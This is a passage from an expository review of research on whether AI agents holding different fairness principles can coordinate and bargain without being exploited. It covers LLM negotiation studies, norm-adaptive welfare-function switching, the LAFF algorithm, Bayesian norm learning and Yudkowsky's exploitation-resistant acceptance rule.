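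The differences in score are too small to support much of a conclusion. Every agent that had trained against fixed partners defected against all the new partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, yet their scores ranged from 0.702 to 0.783, and Madhushani and colleagues do not explain why. The lead of 0.02 in Stag Hunt is much smaller than this range. In Externality Mushrooms, where five players eat mushrooms that benefit either themselves or others, including less skilled partners from earlier in training helped more, raising the score to 0.764 with mixed SVOs and 0.846 with selfish partners.

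Chicken is the most relevant of these games because it is a bargaining problem. The agent trained with mixed partners learned to swerve against partners that usually drove straight and to drive straight against those that usually swerved. This avoids most crashes, but a stubborn partner gets its preferred outcome. The test doesn't show how agents with different SVOs would treat each other when they first meet, because the tested agent was always selfish.

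Self-driving cars face the same difficulty outside the laboratory because they cannot train with every driver they will meet. Calderone and Oishi describe how Schwarting and co-authors estimated human drivers' SVOs in 2019 from how they merged onto highways and turned left across traffic. The self-driving car then planned its path using its prediction of the human driver's path.

An estimate like this could help in the running game. If a prosocial agent playing as player 1 learns that its partner's angle is below 27°, it can play S and get a match instead of nothing. But player 2's agent may also have estimated its partner's angle and decided to play B. The agents would then fail to match even though each knew what the other originally wanted.

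*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) simulates small societies of language-model agents, some of which help everyone while others help only those who reciprocate, only their family or only themselves. When the agents could not see each other's moral type, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones and cooperated with fewer partners. At least one agent that helped everyone survived in each of the four runs with hidden types, while at least one reciprocal agent survived in two of them. Agents that helped everyone did not need to identify anyone's type, but four runs are too few to establish how large this advantage is.

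Language models may also lack a stable orientation to estimate. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found that every model tested cooperated less in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in a public goods game, where players choose how much to contribute to a shared fund. An angle inferred from a model's behaviour in one game may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

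## Language-model agents with different fairness principles

A language model usually has no explicit welfare function. Its training and the instructions in its prompt determine which outcomes it favours. Two language-model agents will therefore run into normative disagreement only if they favour different principles and stick to them when the other objects. If one gives way, they will reach an agreement, but that agent's principal may get a worse deal without noticing.

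### What models treat as fair

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models from 2024 to divide goods fairly between people who valued them differently. They gave each model each problem 100 times and compared its answers with human answers from an earlier study. One of their illustrations has two people and three goods.

| Allocation | Payoffs | What it achieves |
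|---|---|---|
| Person 1 gets goods 1 and 3, person 2 gets good 2 | 80, 40 | Largest total |
| Person 1 gets good 1, person 2 gets goods 2 and 3 | 45, 65 | Best result for the worse-off person |
| Person 1 gets good 3, person 2 gets good 1, nobody gets good 2 | 35, 35 | Exact equality |

People often chose the most equal allocation in problems like this. The models rarely did, unless it was also envy-free, meaning nobody would prefer someone else's share. Only GPT-4o made much use of money to reduce inequality. But when the researchers listed possible allocations and asked which was fairest, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently chose equal ones.

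A model's fairness principle can depend on whether it is writing an answer or choosing one. A negotiating agent does both, since it makes offers and judges the other side's. It could propose an unequal deal and then consider an equal counter-offer fairer. An instruction to "be fair" would not prevent this, because the researchers had asked for the fairest allocation in both cases.

When Hosseini and Khanna told models to care about a particular kind of fairness, the models did not follow the instruction consistently, although GPT-4o did better than the others. All four models also changed their answers when the prompt made them one of the recipients, whereas people's answers did not change significantly. An agent that bargains for a principal is in much the same position as a recipient, so its answers as a neutral judge may predict poorly how it will bargain.

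Researchers also give models the standard test of social value orientation. The test-taker makes six choices about how to divide points with someone else, and the averages give an angle:

SVO = arctan((average for other − 50) / (average for self − 50))

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) gives the usual cut-offs, which class anyone with an angle between about 22° and 57° as cooperative, or prosocial. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such tests, reports that models mostly score as prosocial. But an agent at 45° may be aiming for either the largest total or equal payoffs, as the previous section showed, so two models could both be classed as prosocial and still favour different matches.

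Models from different developers bargain differently. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Affonso found that Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50% and that OpenAI's newest models offered less. A low offer could reflect selfishness rather than a different idea of fairness, so this is weak evidence that the models follow different fairness principles.

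Affonso also found large changes between model versions. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over four generations of Google's Flash models. A principal that upgrades its agent should probably not assume the new one will negotiate like the old one.

### Giving an agent a principle

Chaki and colleagues tried to give language models specific principles in a simulated hospital. Two agents, built on Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, debated how to share intensive-care beds, ventilators, two medicines, nursing hours and surgery slots among eight patients. One agent received passages from a philosophical work, such as Mill's *Utilitarianism* or Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. The other had no ethical guidance or, in the adversarial version, was instructed to favour patients by race, age, gender and wealth. After three rounds,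 each agent submitted a final allocation. The study comprised 600 debates, one for each combination of six ethical frameworks, 50 groups of patients and two kinds of opponent.

The researchers scored each patient by the share of needed resources the patient received. The utilitarian metric multiplies this share by the patient's chance of survival and adds up the results across patients. The Rawlsian metric is the lowest share any patient received, and the egalitarian metric measures inequality in nursing hours. The table shows how the agents with a framework scored when their opponent had no guidance. The paper's results leave out the sixth framework, libertarianism.

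| Framework | Utilitarian metric | Worst-off patient | Inequality (lower is more equal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 5.170 | 0.504 | 0.268 |
| Egalitarian | 5.107 | 0.673 | 0.264 |
| Rawlsian | 4.938 | 0.668 | 0.302 |
| Prioritarian (extra weight for the disadvantaged) | 5.541 | 0.743 | 0.227 |
| Care ethics (attention to dependence and vulnerability) | 5.395 | 0.703 | 0.131 |

The utilitarian agent ranked third on the utilitarian metric, the egalitarian agent third on equality, and the Rawlsian agent fourth on protecting the worst-off patient. The prioritarian agent outscored each of them on the metric that matched that agent's principle.

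Chaki and colleagues suggest that the models have a built-in leaning towards prioritarianism. The scoring may explain the result better. A need counts as fully met if the patient gets any amount of the resource, so one unit of medicine scores the same as 15. An agent that gives everyone a little of everything will therefore do well on most of the metrics, while one that concentrates medicine where it would do the most good, as a utilitarian might, will do worse. The agents did not maximise these metrics, but they may still have been following their principles.

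Some evidence suggests that the agents held on to their principles during the debate. The Rawlsian agent's final allocation gave the worst-off patient a score of 0.668, compared with 0.371 in its unguided partner's allocation. Against the biased agent, the scores were 0.593 and 0.061. The unguided agents, however, seemed to be influenced by their partners. Their utilitarian scores ranged from 4.69 to 5.45, and the five frameworks ranked in the same order on these scores as on their partners' scores.

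However, the study does not test normative disagreement. Every debate pairs an agent that has an ethical framework with one that has none or is deliberately biased, so a Rawlsian agent never debates a utilitarian one, even though the paper describes its agents as having opposing frameworks. The agents also lose nothing if they end with different allocations. A direct test could use the same patients, give the agents rival principles and withhold the resources unless they agree.

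The paper also claims that debate can produce a joint allocation fairer than either agent would have reached alone. But its main results score the two agents' allocations separately, and its one full example is evidence against this claim. The agents quickly agreed on who would get the beds, the ventilator and surgery. They then kept promising more of one medicine to some patients without taking any from others. Only 45 units were available, but one agent's final plan used 50 and the other's 53. The guided agent's score for the worst-off patient fell from 0.50 in its first proposal to 0.25 in its last.

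Chaki and colleagues attribute the failure to converge to Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that no rule for combining individuals' rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking can handle every possible set of rankings and also meet three conditions: the rule respects unanimous preferences, its ranking of any two options doesn't depend on how people rank the others, and no single person dictates the result.

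Arrow's theorem is about general rules that must work for every possible disagreement, and two agents can agree on one allocation without such a rule. Arrow's rules also use only rankings, whereas the metrics in the hospital study compare and add up patients' scores. Once such comparisons are allowed, adding up the scores satisfies all of Arrow's conditions. The agents could instead have failed to converge because of the prompts, the models or the short debate. If they had held rival principles, the main obstacle would have been that neither had a reason to accept the other's.

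### Pairing models from different developers

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) describes a negotiation game in which two agents buy resources from a shared pool to complete private projects. They exchange up to five messages each, then choose their purchases simultaneously. If their combined requests for any resource exceed the supply, both get nothing for that round. Each game has four rounds. The researchers ran 720 games with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, using only scenarios that each model could solve alone when it had all the information.

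The table covers the most competitive scenarios, in which the best joint total was about half of what the agents would get if each could carry out its ideal plan. Efficiency is the joint reward as a share of the best possible joint reward.

| Pair | Rounds with excess demand | Efficiency | Rounds reaching the best joint total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini with itself | 22.7% | 68.2% | 38.4% |
| Claude with itself | 30.0% | 63.7% | 27.5% |
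| Qwen with itself | 38.8% | 56.8% | 32.5% |
| Claude with GPT-5 mini | 10.6% | 79.8% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5 mini with Qwen | 16.9% | 74.0% | 31.9% |
| Qwen with Claude | 29.4% | 63.8% | 21.9% |

Each mixed pair was at least as efficient as the better of its two models was when paired with itself. If the developers had given their models clashing principles, the mixed pairs should have done worse than models paired with themselves. The mixed pairs' efficiency advantage came from avoiding excess demand. Each reached the best joint total less often than the better of its two models did with itself. The advantage also shrank in less competitive scenarios, where a weaker model tended to hold back a stronger one.

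Yao and colleagues suggest that differences in behaviour help when goals conflict. One such difference may be how readily the models give way. Claude followed 44% of explicit first proposals, compared with 32% for Qwen and 21% for GPT-5 mini. The efficiency figures are joint totals, so they don't show whether the model that gave way more often earned less.

The game also gives the agents little reason to disagree on principle. The researchers chose scenarios in which both agents could earn the same amount alone and the best joint plan could favour either of them. As in symmetric Bach or Stravinsky, taking turns would be fair by almost any impartial standard, but the agents seldom did so. The higher earner changed between consecutive rounds 16.3% of the time, and the agents alternated in all four rounds in 2.2% of cases. Most of the failures were therefore probably miscoordination.

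*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with taking turns. In its Battle of the Sexes games, pairs that included an 8-billion-parameter model failed to alternate, unlike pairs of larger models. The smaller model also had difficulty when paired with a copy of itself, which suggests that the problem was a lack of ability rather than a different fairness principle.

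The equal splits in the study by Yao and colleagues are harder to interpret. Both agents requested the same quantity of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds. Claude did this most often (15.9%), followed by Qwen (12.7%) and GPT-5 mini (10.7%). Of all the rounds with equal requests, 48.8% had suboptimal outcomes. Yao and colleagues call these suboptimal cases "perfunctory fairness", because the agents seem to choose an equal split to avoid finding out what each side needs.

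To test this, both agents in the Qwen and GPT-5 mini pairing were shown all the details of each other's projects. Suboptimal equal splits fell from 5.0% to 1.7% of rounds. This makes it unlikely that the agents held equal quantities as a principle, since an agent that did would have kept asking for them. The test doesn't rule out a principle of equal payoffs, because an agent that held it might also have stopped asking for equal quantities once it saw that the two sides needed different resources.

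### Whether talk resolves a disagreement or hides it

In the game's most competitive scenarios, communication raised average efficiency from 18.0% to 63.2% when agents were paired with copies of themselves. Some of this improvement came from sharing information, because neither agent knew the other's projects at the start.

In Bach or Stravinsky, also called the Battle of the Sexes, both agents already know the payoffs, and communication has a less consistent effect. *FAIRGAME* (2025) found that models got better at matching over repeated rounds of the game. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) compared agents with and without the ability to send messages. Messages consistently helped in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the trend over repeated rounds of Bach or Stravinsky went the other way. Results varied widely between models and languages, and the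 study ran fewer trials of this game to save on computing costs. Still, one would expect this pattern if agents sometimes use messages to press for the match they prefer.

Agents may also fail to act on what they have agreed. Yao and colleagues used a language model to label the transcripts, and it labelled agents as abandoning an agreement in 17.1% of rounds, and in 41.7% of rounds with excess demand. Sometimes an agent proposed a split and then worked out a new one from scratch when it was time to buy. Showing agents each other's projects lowered the rate only from 14.8% to 13.8% in the pairing tested. The labels agreed only moderately with human judgements, but if the rates are roughly right, two agents that settled on a common fairness principle might still fail to apply it.

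*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticPay, a set of 160 simulated negotiations over things like apartments, taxi rides and food deliveries. Buyers and sellers negotiate a price along with other terms, such as the length of a lease, without knowing how much the other side values each term. They reach a deal when they propose identical contracts.

Principles need not conflict in these negotiations, because the price can serve the same purpose as payments in the running game. The agents can choose the other terms to make the total gain as large as possible, then look for a price that splits it evenly.

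The agents almost always reached a deal, but seldom one that was both efficient and even. Negotiations timed out in 0.6 to 8.2% of cases, depending on the model, and the average agreement captured only 57 to 67% of the possible gains. At most 8.9% of any model's agreements met both standards, although the standard for "even" was loose enough that a fully efficient deal split 72% to 28% would pass. Of Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreements, 21.2% were close to fully efficient, but only 8.5% were also even. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 14.5% and 8.1%.

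Some agents may have agreed to deals that were worse for one side than no deal. When Liu and colleagues counted failed negotiations and such loss-making deals as zero, GPT-5.4's average total was only 41% of the maximum. Timeouts ended only 3.1% of its negotiations, so they cannot explain most of this drop. Each model played both buyer and seller, so these results do not reflect conflict between different developers' models.

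Such deals may happen because language models concede too readily. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared 216 people, two language models from 2024 and purpose-built Bayesian agents in the same trading game. Groups of three exchanged coloured chips that each player valued differently. The Bayesian agents estimated what the others would accept and proposed the trade with the highest expected profit for themselves.

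The Bayesian agents' proposals often failed, but their groups still captured 74 to 80% of the possible gains. In the three-colour version, people captured 59% and GPT-4o captured 62%. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. This seems to have served as a simple fairness norm, although equal numbers of chips could have very different values. The language models tended to offer more chips than they asked for, sometimes at a loss, and other copies of the same model usually accepted.

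Affonso's bargaining results are also consistent with this. In the usual version of the game he used, two players each demand a share of a sum and get what they asked for if the demands total no more than the sum. Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41%, so two of them would typically agree but leave 18 to 36% of the money unclaimed.

Qian and colleagues warn that a more aggressive counterpart could exploit such a model, but their groups never mixed different kinds of agent. The usual measures of success could easily miss the problem. A test that counted only agreements would give a perfect score to a pair in which one agent always gives way. In the running game, if player 1's agent always gives way once its partner objects to B, the agents match on S every time, and player 1's principal gets 2 instead of 4. If player 2's agent always gives way instead, they match on B every time, and player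 2's principal gets 1 instead of 2.

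## Agents that can switch between welfare functions

An agent can give way selectively rather than to every objection. Stastny and colleagues propose a *norm-adaptive* policy, in which an agent knows several welfare functions and can switch when its partner seems to be following a different one.

Formally, a norm-adaptive policy has a set of at least two norms and a rule that picks one of them based on everything the agent has observed. The rule must pick each norm after at least one possible history. In the running game, "play B until the first mismatch, then play S" is a norm-adaptive policy. If the partner always plays S, the two agents match from the second round on. But if the partner has the reverse policy, starting with S and changing to B, both agents switch after the first round and never match.

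### Drawing again after a disagreement

The norm-adaptive version of the 2021 tit-for-tat algorithm takes a set of welfare functions instead of one. The agent starts by acting on one function, chosen at random or from a ranking. If its partner's actions don't fit that function, the agent checks whether they fit another in the set. If they do, the agent chooses again. It punishes only actions that fit none of the functions.

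Suppose the two agents hold n₁ and n₂ functions, have m in common, and draw independently with equal probabilities. The first agent draws a shared function with probability m/n₁, and the second draws the same one with probability 1/n₂. The chance of a match on each draw is therefore

m/(n₁ × n₂)

and the expected number of draws, including the successful one, is n₁n₂/m.

| Functions held | Chance of a match per draw | Expected draws |
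|---|---|---|
| Two and one, sharing one | 1/2 | 2 |
| Two each, sharing both | 1/2 | 2 |
| Four each, sharing all | 1/4 | 4 |
| Four each, sharing one | 1/16 | 16 |
| None shared | 0 | Never match |

Agents with larger sets of welfare functions are more likely to share one, but their search can also take longer. The formula slightly underestimates the chance of a match when different functions select the same outcome. If both agents hold the four rules compared earlier, the chance of a match in the running game is 3/8 rather than 1/4, because the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules agree.

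The loss from the delay depends on how quickly an agent can recognise a disagreement. In the running game, an agent can do this in one round, so two agents that both hold the utilitarian and egalitarian functions lose one round on average. In the game with joint and solo jobs, a single choice of a solo job could be selfish or egalitarian, so the agent needs to watch for longer before it can tell which.

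Stastny and colleagues note that an agent doesn't have to draw evenly, and could favour the functions its partner is likely to hold or the ones it prefers itself. The second option is tempting because one agent can take it without delaying a match. If player 2's agent draws evenly between B and S, the chance of a match is 1/2 even if player 1's agent favours B. But if each agent puts 90% on its own principal's favourite, the chance of a match falls to 18% and they need between five and six draws on average.

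### Results with two welfare functions

In the running game, agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no function in common. In the asymmetric Coin Game, where the inequity-averse function again stood in for the egalitarian one, Stastny and colleagues report these scores for pairs with at least one norm-adaptive agent:

| First player's functions | Second player's functions | Score |
|---|---|---|
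| Utilitarian | Both | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | Both | 0.95 |
| Both | Utilitarian | 0.85 |
| Both | Inequity-averse | 0.91 |
| Both | Both | 0.91 |

The worst pairing of single-function agents, a utilitarian first player with an inequity-averse second player, scored 0.12. Giving both functions to the second player raised the score to 0.69, and giving them to the first player instead raised it to 0.91.

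Flexibility did not always help. Two utilitarian agents had scored 0.82, so that pair did worse when the second player gained an extra function. This is probably because a flexible agent sometimes starts with the inequity-averse function, and its utilitarian partner, which cannot recognise that function, punishes it. The opposite mixed pair's score fell from 0.92 to 0.85 when the inequity-averse first player became flexible. These differences may be partly noise.

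The paper claims that replacing a single-function agent with one that also holds other functions leaves neither player worse off. In the running game, this is true if the partner has only one function and the new agent starts with the function the old agent used. If the new agent picks its first function at random, it can mismatch with a partner that the old agent matched immediately. If the partner's agent can already switch functions, player 1's principal can lose by using an agent that can switch too, because that agent no longer gets B every time.

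### The price of being flexible

An agent that accepts two principles ends up following whichever one an inflexible partner insists on. When both agents are flexible, they are equally likely to settle on either match. The table shows the payoffs in the running game once the agents have stopped searching, with player 1's payoff listed first.

| Player 1's agent | Partner accepts only S | Partner accepts either |
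|---|---|---|
| Accepts only B | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Accepts either | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

For the principals, this is a game of Chicken. Each does best if its own agent insists and the other's is flexible, and both get nothing if both agents insist. A principal should choose a flexible agent if it thinks the other agent is more than one-third likely to insist.

Being able to deploy flexible agents can still help a lot. In the equilibrium where the principals choose at random, each deploys a flexible agent with probability 2/3, and their agents fail to match only 1/9 of the time. The principals' expected payoffs are about 2.67 and 1.33, twice those in the random equilibrium without flexible agents.

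The agent's set of welfare functions also limits how far a partner can push it. In the earlier game with payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), an agent that holds only impartial functions will never follow its partner to (1, 11). In the running game, a partner can push player 1's payoff down from 4 to 2, or player 2's from 2 to 1, but a permanent mismatch would leave either player with nothing. A partner that sincerely believes in equality pushes a flexible player 1 to S just as effectively as one that pretends to.

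### An upper bound on cross-play

Stastny and colleagues argue that agents face a trade-off between cooperating with many kinds of partner and avoiding *exploitability*, which is how much a partner can gain at their expense by being less flexible or demanding more. They base this argument on an upper bound on what agents with different welfare functions can get in cross-play.

Write Vᵢ(w, w′) for player i's payoff when player 1's agent follows welfare function w and player 2's agent follows w′. If two agents with the same function are always in equilibrium with each other, the argument given earlier for the Coin Game implies that

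V₁(w, w′) ≤ V₁(w′, w′)

V₂(w, w′) ≤ V₂(w, w)

In words, the *partner's* function sets each player's limit.

The paper states something stronger, that each player gets at most the smaller of its two self-play payoffs:

Vᵢ(w, w′) ≤ min{Vᵢ(w, w), Vᵢ(w′, w′)}

This follows if each agent carries the principle that favours its own principal, because the partner's principle then gives that principal the smaller payoff. It doesn't follow when the agents carry principles that favour the other side, as this game shows:

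| | Player 2 plays X | Player 2 plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays X | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 plays Y | 2.5, 1.5 | 2, 3 |

Both matches are equilibria. If the players can only choose between outright matches, the utilitarian function selects X, where the total payoff is 6, and the egalitarian function selects Y, where the smaller payoff is 2. If player 1's agent is egalitarian and player 2's is utilitarian, both yield, and the players get 2.5 and 1.5. The paper's bound would limit them to 2 and 1, while equilibrium alone gives bounds of 5 and 3.

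The paper also assumes that some other outcome is better than the cross-play result. In this example, that is true only if the players share a coin. The egalitarian function then selects X one fifth of the time and Y otherwise, which gives each player 2.6. In cross-play, the same pair of agents gets 3 and 1.4. A fair coin toss between X and Y would give them 3.5 and 2, which is more for both, so the assumption holds. But the cross-play payoffs still exceed the paper's limits, which are now 2.6 and 1.

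The correction matters because the paper's bound does not depend on which player has which agent. In the Coin Game, the single-function scores of 0.12 and 0.92 suggest that this assignment can matter a great deal, although the trained agents may not have been in exact equilibrium.

The trade-off remains when each agent favours its own side. In the running game, a utilitarian player 1 and an egalitarian player 2 can get at most 2 and 1, respectively. If they match on B in a share b of rounds and on S in a share s, these limits require 4b + 2s ≤ 2 and b + 2s ≤ 1. Adding half the first inequality to the second gives 3(b + s) ≤ 2, so the agents can match in at most two thirds of rounds.

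The agents can match more often only if at least one gives its partner a reason to insist. Suppose player 2's egalitarian agent always gives way to B. Player 1's principal can then replace its egalitarian agent with a utilitarian one and get 4 instead of 2, so the egalitarian pair is no longer in equilibrium. Stastny and colleagues point out that communication doesn't remove this limit. Communicating, or giving way only some of the time, might still help agents reach it.

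If the agents swap principles, the limits become 4 for player 1 and 2 for player 2, the most each can get from any match. Player 1's egalitarian agent can then accept B from player 2's utilitarian agent without rewarding it for insisting, because B gives player 2 only 1.

### Switching strategies but not standards

In *Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games*, DiGiovanni and Tewari (2022) present Lead and Follow Fairly (LAFF), an algorithm designed to be flexible while guarding against exploitation. LAFF contains several sub-algorithms. One learns a best response to the partner, another enforces the most profitable deal it can, a third enforces an egalitarian deal, and a fourth plays a safe strategy. LAFF tries them in a fixed order, starting with those that could earn the most, and moves on when its average payoff falls too far below the current target. If the best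 response earns less than a set fairness threshold, LAFF enforces the egalitarian deal instead.

The paper illustrates this with a version of Chicken. If both players yield, each gets 0.5. If both insist, they crash and get nothing. If only one insists, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0.25. The egalitarian deal is to decide who yields by a fair coin toss, which gives each player an average of 0.625. If LAFF follows the coin toss but its partner always insists, the partner gets 1 half the time and nothing the other half. That averages 0.5, so the partner would do better by accepting the deal. LAFF averages 0.125 against such a partner, less than the 0.25 it would get by always yielding.

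DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that, with high probability, LAFF's average shortfall from its target shrinks towards zero against several classes of partner, including learners that accept any enforceable deal and learners that insist on the egalitarian one. A partner that tries to exploit LAFF earns less per round than it would under the egalitarian deal. The proof assumes that both players know all the payoffs, and it covers exploiters only if they have limited memory and an enforceable egalitarian deal exists.

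LAFF switches strategies readily, but its standard of fairness is fixed. Suppose it plays as player 2 in the running game against an agent that always plays B on utilitarian grounds. LAFF's best response earns it 1. If its fairness threshold is the egalitarian payoff, LAFF will treat its partner as an exploiter and the two will mostly mismatch. Lowering the threshold to 1 would solve this, but LAFF would then also accept a selfish partner that demands B.

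LAFF could fail to coordinate even with another egalitarian agent, because it measures gains from what each player can guarantee for itself, whatever the other does. In the running game, these guarantees are 4/3 and 2/3, so under LAFF's egalitarian deal both players choose B in two ninths of rounds, for average payoffs of about 2.44 and 1.78. An egalitarian agent that measures gains from the mismatch payoffs always plays S, so the two agents would choose different actions in those rounds.

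Switching rules also have limits. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies (2022)* proves that in some repeated games, whatever strategy an agent uses, some adaptive partner will make it earn less than the best strategy from a fixed list would have. One difficulty is that trying a strategy can change how the partner behaves. An agent that accepts S once to see what happens may teach its partner to hold out for S.

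### Learning which norm is in force

A different approach is to learn the local norm by watching. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that assume everyone around them follows a common set of norms while pursuing their own interests. If others repeatedly pass up something they would want, such as apples in someone else's territory, the agent becomes more confident that a norm forbids it. It updates its belief in each possible norm by Bayes' rule:

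new belief in norm ∝ probability of the observed actions if the norm holds × old belief in norm

The agent can then follow every norm whose probability exceeds a threshold, or sample norms according to their probabilities and follow the sampled norms for a while.

In the main test, a newcomer watched three experienced agents in a world of orchards and a river that needed cleaning. It learned most of the five active norms, out of 68 candidates, within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learned habits by trial and error had needed millions. On average, it identified 83% of the active norms, but only 32% of the norms it inferred were active. For instance, it concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55% dirty, because the others kept the river clean, so it never saw anyone move in those conditions. It also had trouble learning that farmers must pay cleaners, apparently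 because farmers often failed to catch up with the cleaners they owed.

These agents have different beliefs about which norm is in force, whereas agents in normative disagreement differ over which norm should be. In the running game, suppose player 1's agent thinks the norm is probably B, player 2's thinks it is probably S, and each wants only to comply. Every mismatch then gives both agents evidence that they were wrong. If an agent instead favours S because S protects the worse-off player, the same mismatch shows it what its partner is doing, but not whether B is fair.

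Even agents that don't care which norm they settle on need some randomness to coordinate. Suppose each agent starts with odds of 5 to 1 on its own norm, treats each move it observes as 9 to 1 evidence for the norm that move follows, and acts on the more probable norm. After the first mismatch both agents switch norms, and after the second both switch back, so they never match. If they instead sample norms according to their beliefs, they will eventually match by chance, and the match will strengthen both agents' belief in the same norm.

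Oldenburg and Tan found that three learners with no established norms to copy converged on shared ones in this way, though many of these norms served no purpose. Convergence is a good result if the agents only need to agree on something, but it doesn't ensure that the shared norms are fair to their principals. The agents also sampled new norms every 10 steps, which probably led them to abandon long tasks such as cleaning the river, and over three generations the population forgot its obligations. Similarly, an agent that resamples its welfare function too often could be hard for a partner to predict.

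The experiments did not include punishment, and the designers gave the agents a motive to comply. A partner could exploit such an agent by acting as if the norm the partner prefers were already established.

Current language models are much less capable of learning norms this way. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) placed models in simulated cafés, shops and other settings with a hidden, arbitrary rule, such as an unusual way of queueing. Each model had 200 steps to work out the rule from others' behaviour and from the public penalties for breaking it, and then had to complete new tasks without a violation. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When told the rule, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 90.7%, so most of its difficulty was in discovering the rule.

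The models learned mainly from their own penalties. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that one kind of move was forbidden, saw other agents make 173 such moves without penalty, and changed its mind only after being penalised itself. A bargaining agent that learned like this would need to fail before it adapted, even if it had watched its partner deal with others. Telling agents each other's principles may work better than asking them to infer these from behaviour, if the principals have no reason to misstate them. But NormGym's rules are fixed and arbitrary, and models might recognise a familiar fairness principle more easily.

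### Norms for switching, and learning to switch

Agents that can change norms also need compatible ways of changing them, which a higher-order norm could provide. For example, both agents could draw again after a mismatch and stay after a match. Developers may find it easier to agree on this rule than on a welfare function, since it doesn't specify which match is best.

The details of a switching rule can favour one side. Suppose each agent starts with its principal's favourite welfare function and switches to the other after a fixed number of mismatches. If player 1's agent waits three rounds and player 2's waits five, player 1's agent switches first and they settle on S, so each developer has a reason to make its agent wait longer than the other. If both wait three rounds, they switch together and mismatch again. If both agents instead redraw a function at random after a mismatch, their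 developers still have to decide what probability to give each function.

The 2021 algorithm uses a handwritten list of welfare functions and a handwritten procedure for switching between them. Stastny and colleagues suggest learning both instead. No published system appears to have learned when to switch between welfare functions. The closest recent work is probably *REGAETuning out of Rabbit Holes in Mixed-Motive, Contextual Bandit Problems* (Pedersen and Crandall, 2026), in which agents learn when to use each of several ready-made behaviours, such as always defecting or reciprocating.

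Pedersen and Crandall found that the training method made a large difference to how flexible agents were. Under a standard method, in which an agent mostly repeats what has worked and occasionally experiments, agents tended to settle on one behaviour. Of the 90 agents trained this way in a three-player stag hunt, 41 always hunted the hare and 49 always hunted the stag, whatever their partners did. Pedersen and Crandall's alternative starts with purely random choices, trains a model on the results, and then refines the model.

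Each agent's score was the lower of two results, one with cooperative partners and one with uncooperative partners. The average score across three games was 0.418 with the new method and 0.188 with the standard one. A similar approach might teach an agent to choose between utilitarian and egalitarian behaviour, but the researchers would have to choose a welfare function before they could score the agent. This is because the result with cooperative partners compares the agent's payoff with what it would get if everyone cooperated. For player 1 in the running game, that benchmark is 4 if cooperating means following the utilitarian function and 2 if it means following the egalitarian one.

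## Accepting unequal deals without rewarding unfair demands

An agent that always follows an inflexible partner's principle rewards inflexibility, but one that never does so gets nothing in the running game whenever the two disagree. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) suggests a middle course, in which an agent accepts a deal it considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under the deal the agent considers fair.

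Yudkowsky's example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 3 each per round for mutual cooperation and 2 each for mutual defection. Cooperating throughout gives (12, 12), and a breakdown, in which both defect throughout, gives (8, 8). The first agent considers (12, 12) fair. Its partner thinks this favours the first agent and considers (11, 13) fair. (The numbers are only illustrative, since the game's other payoffs don't quite allow (11, 13).)

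If the first agent accepted (11, 13), its partner would gain a point from having a different idea of fairness, and other agents would have a reason to adopt the same idea. But the first agent can accept (10, 11). The partner then gets 11, less than the 12 it would have had by agreeing to (12, 12), so it loses a point by insisting. The partner can accept for a similar reason, since the first agent gets less than the 11 that the partner considers fair. Both do better than if negotiations broke down, and neither has to work out whether the other is sincere.

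To find such a deal, each agent makes a list that starts with the deal it considers fair and gets steadily worse for both sides. In Yudkowsky's example list, (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), the agent loses two points at each step and its partner loses one. With the same steps, the first agent's list here is (12, 12), (10, 11), (8, 10), and its partner's is (11, 13), (10, 11), (9, 9), so both lists include (10, 11).

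Suppose the partner exaggerates and claims that (10, 14) is fair. Its list becomes (10, 14), (9, 12), (8, 10), and the lists now meet at (8, 10). The partner loses one point by exaggerating, although the first agent loses two.

### Accepting some of the time

An agent can also accept the unfair deal itself, but only with some probability. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested accepting (11, 13) 80% of the time and letting the negotiation break down otherwise. The partner then expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as it would get from the deal the first agent considers fair. The first agent expects 10.4, so both do better than at (10, 11). At exactly 80% the partner loses nothing by insisting, so the agent should accept slightly less often.

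The ultimatum game, in which one player makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, illustrates how this works for larger demands. Suppose the players are dividing 12 units and the responder considers 6 each fair. If the proposer offers 5 and keeps 7, the responder accepts with a probability just under 6/7. The proposer then expects just under 6 units, so it gains nothing by making the low offer. The responder expects about 4.3 units, and together they expect about 10.3 of the 12.

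| Offer | Proposer keeps | Accept with probability just under | Responder expects about | Units that survive on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 86% | 4.3 | 10.3 |
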